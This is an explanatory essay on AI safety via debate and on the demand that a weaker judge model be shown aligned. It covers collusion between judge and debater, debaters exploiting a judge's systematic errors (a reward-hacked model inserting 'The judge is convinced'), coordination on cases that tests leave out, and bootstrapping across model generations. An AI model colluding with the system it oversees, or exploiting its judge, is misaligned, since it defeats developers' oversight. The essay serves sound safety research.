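# Trusting a weaker model to judge AI debates: the assumption that it can be proved aligned, and why debate needs it to scale

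## How debate works and what its judge does

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two capable systems, the debaters, argue about an answer in front of a less capable judge, and the judge's verdict decides which of them earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and intended the judge to be human. In much of the later work, the judge is a weaker AI model, so the scheme depends on that model's verdicts.

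### Feedback on work that people cannot check

Developers already train models on human feedback. A person rates the model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard that is. For some tasks, such as labelling an image, a human can demonstrate what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the human cannot do the task but can recognise success. Harder still are tasks where a person can study a finished answer and its explanation and miss the flaw. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real without more help. Debate continues this process, with two systems raising and answering objections until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

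Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems whose work humans cannot check directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider research tasks inside an AI company that would each take a person five to fifteen days. Developers could grade only a few answers if they had to redo the research for each one.

### One debate, step by step

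Suppose a company is about to sign a 3,000-page supply contract and wants to know whether the supplier could raise its fees without the company's consent. Debater A says no. Debater B says yes and cites clause 412, on page 1,906, which lets the supplier adjust its fees every January. A replies that clause 412 is subject to clause 7, which requires the company's written consent to any change in fees. B replies that the last sentence of clause 7 exempts adjustments for inflation.

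By now the debaters disagree only about the meaning of one sentence. That is the leaf question, the small final one that the judge decides. The judge reads the sentence, finds the exemption and rules for B, so training rewards B and penalizes A.

The judge has given a verdict on 3,000 pages after reading a few dozen words. If B wins, the verdict is justified because one bad clause settles the matter. A win for A is less direct evidence. The judge has learned only that the clause B chose was harmless, and infers that the rest are harmless too because B stood to gain from finding a bad one and had the whole contract to search. A verdict for A is therefore only as reliable as B's search. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but the result of one game is some evidence of who plays better.

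Their own long-document example is a mathematical proof of thousands of pages, in which one debater names a lemma on page 1729 as the first mistake. Because it said "first", that debater cannot switch to another lemma when the objection fails. Throughout the game, a debater that switches to a new line of argument concedes the old one and loses. The debaters must also be unable to forge the evidence. If B could invent the last sentence of clause 7, reading it carefully would not help the judge.

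### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see a question q, state answers a₀ and a₁, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistake pass. The developer trains the debaters by self-play, the method the program AlphaZero used to learn Go. Copies of one system play each other, so the opponent improves as fast as the player. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

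Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, a false answer loses against a good opponent, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They hope this is true of every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing only their own. They also stress that the rules don't force either debater to lie, since both may give the same answer and neither is assigned a false one to defend.

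They present all this as a hypothesis. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the setting, and they knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play reaches the honest equilibrium. They describe one possible failure in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to catch lies through lack of practice, then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

### What the theory takes for granted about the judge

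Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a reason to expect much from a weak judge. In this analysis, the human is replaced with a program H that takes in a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. The problems such a program can solve alone form the class P. If another system can give H a proposed solution x to check, the problems that can be solved form the class NP. One example is making a school timetable without clashes, which is hard to devise but easy to check.

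An opponent can then answer x with an objection y. Debater A wins if there is some x for which H returns 1 whatever y the opponent tries, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

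Counting primes, an example from the same paper, shows how little H has to do. Debater A states how many primes there are up to a trillion and how many fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and B says which. A then splits that half in two, and so on. After about forty splits, the debaters disagree about a single number. H only has to test whether that number is prime and do some addition along the way.

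H does have to get that one test right, though. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can *choose* a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the correct answer. H is a fixed procedure, chosen as part of the construction because it is correct on the small questions that reach it. Suppose H's only error were to classify 91, which is 7 × 13, as prime. There are 25 primes up to 100, but a debater that answered 26 could defend its answer against any challenge from an honest opponent. It would claim 91 as the extra prime, the dispute would narrow to that number, and H would rule in its favour. H would be right about 99 of the first 100 numbers, but debate would give the wrong count of primes for every range that starts at 1 and includes 91.

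Optimal play finds the answer implied by the rulings of the judge, H, whatever H is. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a later refinement of the theory, makes this explicit in its definitions. A debater's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier gives a particular output, which reflects the truth only if the verifier suits the problem. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results only analogies and leave open whether people judge well enough for the analogy to hold.

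### Three demands on a judge

H meets by stipulation three demands that a real judge has to meet in fact.

One is competence, meaning that the judge can tell which side is right about the leaf question. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capacity becomes the practical limit, and they ask whether humans are above that threshold. Their main worry is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, an honest opponent may have no winning reply. They suggest taking majority votes among several judges, training people to judge, and finding out which kinds of question people cannot judge with confidence.

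A judge needs good faith as well as competence. A lawyer in the supplier's pay can understand clause 7 and still rule that it contains no exemption. Here, an aligned judge is one that tries to give the verdict its human principals would endorse on reflection and does not favour a debater for ends of its own. Competence makes a judge without good faith more dangerous, because a skilled judge can save its false verdicts for cases nobody will re-examine. Buhl and colleagues also separate the two, asking first for evidence that human judgement contains little systematic error, and then for evidence that a model simulating that judgement does not deliberately misrepresent it, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

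Robustness means that the judge stays accurate even when debaters have learned what sways it. The judge that misread 91 was highly competent by any ordinary test but had no robustness. The one experiment in the 2018 paper gives a real example on a very small scale. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, then held it fixed as the judge. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one committed themselves to rival digits and took turns revealing pixels. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered over the digits, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater could not point to the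 blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. The debaters could consult the judge freely while choosing their moves, and they found the errors it was prone to. Random errors average out over the course of training, as Buhl and colleagues note. A systematic error, one that recurs on a recognisable kind of input, does not, because a debater can learn to exploit it.

### When a model replaces the human

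Irving and colleagues already expected models to judge most debates, because human time is expensive. They planned to collect verdicts from people and use them to train a reward predictor, a model that estimates how a person would rule. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the predictor would not need to be as capable as the debaters. The developer could test the predictor by showing the same debates to people, whose verdicts remained the standard.

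In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton use a language model instead of a person to judge each debate, and its decision directly becomes the training reward. They expect developers to use current AI systems in this way to train the next generation, while people design the rules of debate, audit the results and revise the protocol.

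Replacing a human judge with a model affects all three demands on the judge: competence, good faith and robustness. Evidence about human competence does not transfer to models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) allows either to judge, but reports gains for people and mixed results for models. The change is larger for good faith. A developer has ordinary reasons to think that a hired human judge wants to get the answer right, and ordinary remedies if the judge does not. A model's aims come from training, and debate was meant to solve the problem of unreliable training. On robustness, people on a panel disagree and tire in different ways, whereas one model with fixed weights tends to repeat its mistakes, and the debaters face it in every round of training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimisation against any fixed source of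 reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. They suggest that the opposing debater could do this.

### Two conditions for comparison

To find out whether debate helps a judge, experimenters need to know how well the judge does without it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with two main alternatives. In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the possible answers and picks one without hearing any argument. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may question it.

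In standard consultancy, the experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A judge that believed everything it heard would score 50%, so consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, and if it chose correctly nine times in ten, the same judge would score 90%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly argues that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Kenton and colleagues accept that beating consultancy is modest evidence and that clearly beating direct answering would be stronger evidence. Open consultancy also has a drawback, because the credulous judge's 90% score depends entirely on the consultant and would disappear if the consultant chose to mislead.

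### The assumption

Debate with a judge model assumes that the judge tries to give the verdict its human principals would endorse on reflection. It also assumes that the judge succeeds reliably enough that arguing for a true answer earns more reward than arguing for a false one. Both assumptions must hold on the leaf questions that debaters trained to win will put to the judge.

The assumption about the judge varies in strength from one author to another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests only a narrow prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than the alternatives in domains where the right answer can be verified. Buhl and colleagues' argument requires simulated human judgement to reward correct answers "sufficiently reliably" over the questions it actually receives, with a bound on systematic error. They expect this to be among the hardest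 parts of their argument to establish. The most demanding version requires proof that the judge model is aligned before anyone trains a debater on its verdicts.

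## The case that the judge model must first be shown to be aligned

People cannot judge all the debates that training requires. Suppose a developer trains its debaters on one million debates, and a person needs ten minutes to read and judge each one. That comes to about 167,000 hours, or 83 working years. A large company could pay for that once, but it would have to pay again for every new model and every change to the rules, and debates would still need judging after training ends. In the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI research agent works in an offline datacentre for twelve hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and any of its actions can be debated. If the agent took 1,000 actions in a run, judging them at ten minutes each would take a person about four working weeks, which is longer than the human labour the run replaced.

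Researchers at Google DeepMind argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that having humans oversee every action of a very powerful model will be too expensive, even if methods such as debate let people assess any single action. They expect a limited number of human verdicts to prevent harm in the average case, but those verdicts may not catch a system that almost always behaves well and fails badly in rare situations. Finding such failures requires overseeing far more inputs, so developers give the task to cheaper AI judges, which are typically weaker than the systems they oversee. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, similarly argues that people lack the time to judge every debate, so developers may need models that predict human feedback.

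### Why the judge is a special case

The rules of debate give a debater a reason to be honest, whatever its other goals. If lying loses debates, a debater that pursues only reward will tell the truth, so the developer doesn't have to train it to value honesty beforehand. The rules give the judge no such reason, because no opponent challenges its verdict and its reward doesn't depend on being right. The developer has to establish the judge's good faith in some other way.

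The honest debater cannot make up for a bad judge either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states that "exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as such." If a judge that favors A ignores the exemption B quoted from the supply contract, training penalizes B even though B is right.

Much of the literature on debate acknowledges this dependence. The Google DeepMind researchers write that "we must also consider the risk that the judge itself is misaligned". They point out that a judge only evaluates outputs, so it has few ways to affect the world, which considerably limits the danger. The main remaining risk they see is collusion, in which a misaligned judge chooses not to flag bad behaviour by the system it oversees, something it could do with no power beyond giving verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes the safety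 case as dependent on "debate supplying a trusted reward signal". In a forum version of that safety case, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, names "good human input" as a key assumption, alongside a debate protocol that defeats unanswerable false arguments and evidence that the debaters are not holding back. The signal must be one that developers can trust, but these statements do not explain what would justify that trust.

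### From the agent's answers back to the judge

Buhl and colleagues set out in most detail what such trust would have to rest on. They make four key claims about their research agent:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. It has come close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain by changing its policy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
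3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat looser bound, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The second claim involves the judge. Developers use debate because nobody can check the agent's answers against the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare them instead with the output of M, an ideal procedure that would take far too much computation to run. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument, breaks each claim into subclaims as far as they will go, and calls a judge at every leaf of the resulting tree. A real debate follows a single path through this tree. If the debaters choose the path well enough, the debate should give the same answer as M.

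M calls S, a simulated human judge, which in practice is the judge model. S imitates H, the human judgement that the developer would have used if people had the time. H can be an average over several people. The agent's answers are therefore true only if they match M's, M's structure leads to the truth, and the verdicts M relies on are sound. M must also be stable, so that small inaccuracies don't change its result.

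Buhl and colleagues divide the requirement of sound verdicts into two claims. One is that H has bounded systematic error with respect to reality. They suggest testing this with trial debates, comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics and looking for known biases elsewhere. They caution that good results in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, that people may have biases nobody has identified, and that it is unclear how small the error must be. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes adding methods from cognitive science to such tests.

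The other claim is that S has bounded systematic error with respect to H. Either claim can fail while the other holds. Suppose people tend to believe a proof because it is confidently written. H then departs from the truth, and an S that matches H perfectly reproduces the error. The developer could train the people better or forbid the confident style. Now suppose the style misleads S but not people, or it misleads neither and S rules for the confident debater anyway. Training the people better doesn't help in these cases, because S gives the verdicts.

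### What fails if S misrepresents H

M calls S at every leaf, so a systematic fault in S is a fault in M. Debate is then an efficient way of computing the judgments S would have given. The second key claim fails because M is wrong, although the part of the claim that theorists work on, that the agent's answers match M's exactly, may still hold.

The first key claim can also remain true even if the judge is faulty, which makes matters worse. The claim is meant to rest mainly on an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn high reward. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes if the reward function is bad. An agent that has explored thoroughly under a faulty judge has probably found the judge's faults.

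Continued training, which supports the third claim, uses the same reward function during deployment as before. It keeps the agent from drifting away from whatever S rewards, so if S rewards a certain kind of false answer, continued training preserves the agent's habit of giving it.

The fourth claim still holds as a conditional, but the developer no longer has an error rate to put into it. Suppose effective sabotage of the research takes 20 bad actions and the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run. At an error rate of 0.01%, the developer should expect one bad action. If a blind spot in S lets the true rate rise to 1%, the expected number is 100.

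Two further safeguards also depend on the judge. Before anyone uses the agent's final research paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the paper must be judged true every time. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, all five of five debates would pass it one time in 100,000. But if S judges all five and always accepts that kind of falsehood, the paper passes every time. The developer also resets the datacentre after each run, so that one copy of the agent can't leave plans for the next. But the same judge has rewarded all the copies, so they can repeat the same errors without communicating.

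### One wrong verdict in a thousand

A hypothetical example shows how demanding the requirement on S could be. Suppose an honest debater's argument splits in two, and each part splits again, through ten levels. The honest debater is right about all 1,024 of the resulting leaf questions. The judge errs independently on 0.1% of leaf questions and always gives the same verdict on the same question. The opponent wins if it can steer the debate to a leaf that the judge gets wrong.

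The chance that the judge is right on all 1,024 leaves is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,024 times, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the judge is wrong on at least one leaf, and an opponent who can find that leaf can exploit the error. If the debaters chose the path at random, only one debate in a thousand would end at a leaf the judge gets wrong. A judge can therefore be 99.9% accurate on a random sample of leaf questions and still let a dishonest debater win most of the time.

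Longer arguments need a more accurate judge. To reduce the opponent's chance of having an error available to 1%, the judge's error rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for an argument with 1,024 leaves. With twenty splits, there are more than a million leaves, and the rate would have to fall to about one in 100 million.

The example is deliberately hard on the honest side. The opponent has to find the error, perhaps by trying hundreds of questions on a copy of the judge. An honest debater that knew the judge equally well might choose an argument without the faulty leaf. How often the opponent would succeed in practice depends on how easily it could find errors, and so on whether they follow a pattern.

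How often the opponent has an error available also depends on whether several judges make the same errors. If three judges each erred on 0.1% of questions, independently of one another, a majority of them would be wrong about three times in a million. The opponent would then have an error available in about 0.3% of cases instead of 64%. With three copies of one model, the figure would stay at 64%. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes juries of human judges for this reason, and warns that when jurors share a bias, pooling their verdicts can amplify the error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar result for panels made up of a single model. When the researchers gave most of a panel the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and enlarging the panel from three judges to seven did not help.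 They planted the belief themselves, so the result doesn't show how often models share errors of their own.

### Random and systematic error

Random errors average out in training and systematic ones do not because of how reward adds up over many debates. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, unpredictably and whatever the question. An argument for the truth wins 90% of its debates and an argument for a falsehood wins 10%. Individual rewards are sometimes wrong, but the average over thousands of debates strongly favours honesty. More generally, if the judge errs at random with probability p, the honest side's advantage is

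(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p,

which is positive as long as p is below one half. Noise makes training slower without changing its direction. A debater can't do better by looking for the errors, because they are no more common in one place than in another.

Now suppose a judge is always right except when a debater cites an invented industry standard, which it believes even after the opponent points out that no such standard exists. If one debate in a thousand contains such a citation when training begins, this judge is 99.9% accurate, far better than the noisy one. But in those debates p is 1, the honest side's advantage is −1, and the liar always wins. A debater that tries the trick by chance is rewarded and uses it more often. By the end of training, invented standards may appear in a large share of debates, which would raise the judge's error rate far above 0.1% even though the judge itself hasn't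 changed.

The errors in the tree example lie between these two cases. They are scattered at random over the questions, but the judge repeats each one whenever the same question returns. A debater that finds such an error can exploit it, but this doesn't help it find errors on other questions. With the invented standard, a debater that finds the trick once can reuse it in later debates.

A developer therefore needs to know the judge's accuracy on the questions that trained debaters bring to it, which can differ greatly from its accuracy on the questions they brought at the start of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained on a judge's verdicts without an opponent learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Irving and colleagues had already listed adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err, among the problems that debate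 does not address.

Bad faith is the most dangerous source of systematic error, because a judge that colludes with a debater can choose where to err. A merely incompetent judge has blind spots that nobody chose, and many of them will concern trivial matters. To collude during training, the judge and the debater have to settle on the same signal without the developer noticing, which the Google DeepMind researchers think may be quite difficult.

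### The evidence proposed for S

Buhl and colleagues say the primary way S could depart from H is through deliberate misrepresentation. They suggest ruling this out with an inability argument, in which the developer would test S for capabilities such as deception and instrumental reasoning (working out what steps would serve a goal) and show that it is too weak at them to misrepresent things deliberately. The Google DeepMind researchers also begin with judges that are incapable of collusion. They would test for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training) and strategic reasoning. They add that more powerful judges will need a more sophisticated approach.

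Buhl and colleagues likewise call it an open question whether the inability argument will work for sufficiently capable judge models. It may not, because the judge must follow arguments about deception to decide whether a research agent has faked its data or hidden a bug. The better the judge gets at this, the harder it is to claim that it couldn't deceive anyone itself. A developer can keep the judge weak to preserve the inability argument, but the judge may then not be competent enough for debate.

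If the argument fails, Buhl and colleagues hope that the measures they use against scheming in the rest of the safety case will also work on judges. For the agent, those measures rely on a mostly trusted reward signal. With such a signal, the developer only needs evidence that the agent is pursuing the reward as well as it can, and doesn't have to look for hidden aims. Applying the same measures to the judge requires a trusted signal for the judge's own training. If another model supplies that signal, the developer has to ask whether that model is aligned too.

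People can stop this regress, at least partly. Leaf questions are supposed to be small enough for a person to answer, so the developer can compare a sample of S's verdicts with H's. Nobody can do that for the agent's full answers, and in this respect the judge is much easier to supervise than the debaters. But people have time to check only a sample, which is why S is used in the first place, and a judge acting in bad faith would try to be accurate on any question it expected them to check.

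### Is bounded error enough?

One could object that the argument needs less than alignment, because its claim about S concerns only S's verdicts. A judge that was hostile to its developer would satisfy the claim if it always ruled as people would have ruled, while a well-meaning judge that believed in invented industry standards would not. On this view, the developer should measure how far S departs from H rather than examine its motives.

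The safety case sketch partly supports this objection, because it tolerates a fair amount of bad behaviour. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible consequences, then limit the number of errors and the damage the agent can do with them. The Google DeepMind researchers add that collusion has to be very consistent to succeed. If the judge let a bad action pass only half the time, its other verdicts would probably train the behaviour away.

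The objection is logically correct, because the premise is that the judge's error is bounded, and alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. But the bound is hard to establish. A measured error rate is evidence about unmeasured cases only if the judge behaves similarly in both. If a judge is doing its best, its mistakes come from the limits of its understanding, and a broad enough test has a fair chance of revealing them. If it has its own goals, its mistakes also depend on what it could gain and whether it expects to be checked, so a long record of accurate verdicts is much weaker evidence that it will be accurate in other cases.

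More measurement is of limited help. In the tree example, the judge needed an error rate of about one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, people would have to recheck about 300,000 verdicts and find no mistakes, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. The questions would also have to come from fully trained debaters, and the developer can get such debaters only by training them on the judge's verdicts.

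The objection is weakest where stakes are high. Buhl and colleagues limit their main argument to settings where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. They tentatively hope to extend it to settings where a few would be enough, partly because human judges may err less often when an error would be more severe, so that the remaining errors would matter little. This is plausible for people trying to judge well, but a judge acting in bad faith would make its errors in the cases where they did the most damage.

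The demand that the judge be proved aligned before training is therefore stronger than this safety case requires. The developer has to show either that the judge is unable to misrepresent human judgement systematically or that it isn't trying to. For a weak judge, evidence of inability may be enough. That evidence is less convincing for a judge capable of settling hard leaf questions, so the developer has to rely more on evidence about the judge's aims. The evidence also doesn't have to come before training. A developer that discovered afterwards that the judge was corrupt could discard the debaters and start again, as long as it hadn't yet relied on their work. Buhl and colleagues look for evidence that the error is bounded, which is weaker than a mathematical proof of good intentions, and they concede that their argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

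## The case for letting an earlier trusted model judge its successor

A developer could avoid much of this work by using a model it already trusts as the judge. When a company trains a new system, it has usually been running the previous one for months, and testers and customers have had time to find its faults. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this bootstrapping: "use the previous generation of AI (that has already been aligned) as the judge." If generation 4 is trustworthy, it judges the debates that train generation 5, and generation 5 then judges the debates that train generation 6. The developer needs a first model that people could check for themselves and a reason to think that each model's alignment carries over to the next, but it doesn't need a proof about any of the models.

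### What an earlier model offers

The Google DeepMind researchers plan two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned system, and the second is to limit the harm a system can do if that training fails. Bootstrapping relies on the first, because they expect the earlier model to "try its best" at judging if its training succeeded. They add that bootstrapping doesn't carry over easily to the second, because measures that limit harm are specific to one use. For example, restricting which files a coding agent can change may make a misaligned agent safe to employ, but it doesn't make the same model's verdicts honest.

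A model's good record can therefore mislead, because a year without incidents is evidence about the model and its safeguards together. If people reviewed everything the model wrote, the reviewers may be the reason nothing went wrong. A developer that wants to use the model as a judge needs evidence from work in which it could have cheated but didn't.

If the judge's alignment is in doubt, its limited ability to act on the world is less reassuring in debate than in routine monitoring, because its verdicts are the rewards used to train its successor. Even if the judge can't send messages or run programs, it influences the behavior of a successor that may be able to do both. Under bootstrapping, that successor also becomes the next judge.

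The Google DeepMind researchers consider testing especially useful for such judges. The developer adds a known failure to a real piece of work and checks that the judge objects. In the supply contract example, it could take a correct answer about fees, reverse its conclusion, and see whether the judge still accepts it. The change should be small so that the judge can't tell the constructed case from a real one. Collusion has to be consistent to succeed, so a colluding judge would accept the failure nearly every time, and twenty constructed examples would be enough to distinguish it clearly from an honest judge. Detecting rare errors that could be anywhere takes far larger samples.

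The twenty examples help only if the developer thought of the right kind of failure. A judge and a debater could in principle coordinate on cases the tests leave out. The Google DeepMind researchers, following a suggestion by Shlegeris, would also paraphrase outputs and remove irrelevant information before the judge reads them, which leaves the two models fewer ways to coordinate.

### Weak enough to trust, strong enough to judge

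A judge trusted because it is incapable of collusion must have limited abilities, but debate also needs it to meet some threshold of competence. The Google DeepMind researchers warn that less capable language models may reason about arguments so poorly that their verdicts become a very noisy training signal. They also expect that model judges may need considerable extra training to weigh opposing arguments correctly, which could itself bring a judge closer to being capable of collusion.

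Suppose a model needs a score of at least 60 on some scale of general ability to settle leaf questions reliably, and that above 70 its developer can no longer rule out collusion. Any model scoring between 60 and 70 could serve as judge. If the next generation's debates end in harder leaf questions that require a score of 75, no model qualifies. The theory of debate doesn't guarantee that the score needed to judge reliably will stay below the score above which collusion can't be ruled out.

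There are reasons to hope for a gap between the ceiling and the floor. A model could be good at reading a clause or checking a step in a proof, which the floor requires, but poor at the situational awareness and strategic reasoning that the ceiling limits. Debate is also designed to keep the floor low by having the debaters do the hard work of narrowing the dispute. But developers usually build judges from general-purpose models, which tend to improve at many things together, and we would need experiments to find out how small the leaf questions are in practice and how well weaker models answer them.

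The same finding can count for a model's trustworthiness and against its competence. One of the three main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6 is that the model is unable to undermine the tests of its own alignment. The report supports this claim partly by citing the model's "limited reliability on complex tasks". That limitation is reassuring in a system that might sabotage its developer, but it is a defect in a judge of complex disputes.

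A less capable judge could be enough if it recognised the questions it couldn't settle and passed them on. The Google DeepMind researchers want judges to do this, but they describe language models as "spotty" at reporting their own uncertainty. The judge would also need someone more reliable to pass those questions to.

Bootstrapping removes the upper limit on the judge's capability. If generation 4 is already aligned, the developer has no reason to keep it weak and can use the most capable version of it. Generation 4 must still be capable enough to judge a system stronger than itself, and the argument now depends on whether it is in fact aligned.

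### The dispute over inherited errors

In a 2025 discussion of the Google DeepMind paper on the forum LessWrong, Michael Thiessen challenged this description and Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, defended it (*All of Michael Thiessen's Comments + Replies*).

Thiessen first objected that oversight by debate seemed to assume alignment in many places, such as in supposing that developers can give the judge or the debaters the goal of getting to the truth. Shah rejected this for the debaters, because the rules are supposed to make honesty the winning strategy whatever the debaters want. He agreed that the method assumes developers can give the judge that goal, but didn't see why that was "a terrible assumption". Thiessen accepted the assumption for a human judge but called it "wild" for an AI one. He thought nobody had a fully aligned model or would have one soon. He expected bootstrapping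 to make each model at most as aligned as its predecessor, and probably less. He also cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

Shah thought it could go either way. He argued that a more powerful model is better at finding the inputs on which a model would be misaligned, so the developer can train its successor on a wider variety of situations. He also asked which metric was supposed to be under pressure in the Goodhart's law objection, and thought the objection amounted to little more than the claim that something could go wrong.

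Debate does supply such a metric, the judge's verdict. Thiessen's worry is therefore concrete for systematic errors, such as the belief in invented industry standards. Shah's reply also has force here, because a capable model searching for failures might find the invented standards before the debaters had learned to rely on them. But the search only produces possible failures, and someone still has to recognise that the verdicts on them were wrong. If the same judge does this, the error will go uncorrected.

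The two also disagreed about the evidence from current training. Thiessen said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on people's ratings, already doesn't work. He argued that it hides problems without fixing them, because users can still find prompts that defeat it and because it doesn't make a model care about what they intend. Shah answered that it does work at present. Thiessen called this the crux, and it depends partly on what "aligned" means. Another forum discussion, *ALBA*, defines a model as aligned at capacity c if, for *every* input, it tries to do what we want and has competence c. This strict definition allows a model of modest ability to count as aligned, but it excludes one that behaves well only until someone finds the right prompt.

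### A simple model of inheritance

Let e(t) be the share of debates in which generation t gives the wrong verdict when it acts as judge. As an illustration, suppose that the next generation's error is

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b.

Here b stands for new errors that each generation picks up independently of its judge, such as those caused by faults in its training data. The factor a measures how much of the judge's own error carries over. If a is 0.5, half of the judge's errors reappear in the model trained on its verdicts. If a is 1.2, the new model makes the old errors more often than the judge did, which could happen when debaters learn to exploit them. The table starts from an error of 1% and sets b at 1%.

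| a | Error after ten generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | settles at 2% |
| 0.9 | 6.9% | settles at 10% |
| 1.0 | 11% | rises by one percentage point per generation |
| 1.2 | 32% | grows faster and faster |

Whenever a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a). With a at 0.5, it goes from 1% to 1.5%, then 1.75%, and never passes 2%. Each generation is slightly worse than the one before, as Thiessen predicted, but the error stays bounded, so his prediction is compatible with Shah's optimism about bootstrapping. Whether inheritance is disastrous depends on whether a is above or below 1, which is hard to tell early on. After one generation, the error is 1.5% if a is 0.5 and 2.2% if a is 1.2.

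Even if the error rate stabilizes, it may still be too high. An argument with 1,024 leaf questions needed a judge that erred on about one question in 100,000. For the error rate to settle at that level when a is 0.5, each generation could add new errors on no more than one question in 200,000. If each generation added new errors on 1% of questions, the error rate would settle at 2%, even with half of the inherited errors corrected each time.

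The factor also differs between kinds of error. It should be close to zero for random errors, because they contain no pattern for the successor to learn, and could be well above 1 for systematic ones. The equation fits deliberate misalignment badly. A judge that wanted its successor to have the same aims would reward signs of those aims wherever it could, and the share of bad verdicts could rise from near zero to a large fraction in a single generation.

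### Chains of overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyse chains like this mathematically. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model at the next step. To estimate how often one step would succeed, they had language models play four games against each other. In one, a judge read a three-round debate and chose between two assigned answers. In the others, an overseer looked for a flaw that another model had hidden in a computer program, villagers tried to identify a killer among them, and a monitor tried to keep a simulated AI from escaping its company's control.

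The researchers rated judges and debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at winning the judge over. A developer would want this pattern because it suggests that a model trained for oversight could judge well even when the debaters are very persuasive. The pattern didn't appear on BoolQ, another set of questions, where performance was mostly flat for both judges and debaters.

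A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that a judge beats an equally capable opponent 95% of the time, which is a lead of about 500 points, and that each point of general ability adds one point in the game for both judge and opponent. Suppose also that the developer wants to oversee a system 1,000 points more capable than its first trusted model. If the first model judges that system directly, it is 500 points behind and succeeds about 5% of the time. With five steps of 200 points, each judge is 300 points ahead and succeeds 85% of the time, and all five succeed 44% of the time. With ten steps, each succeeds 91% of the time, but the chance that all ten do falls to 39%.

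Intermediate generations can therefore help a great deal, up to a point. Each one narrows the gap in ability between a judge and the model it judges, but also adds another step at which oversight can fail. Engels and colleagues find that a single step, with no intermediate generations, is best if the overseen side has the advantage at equal ability.

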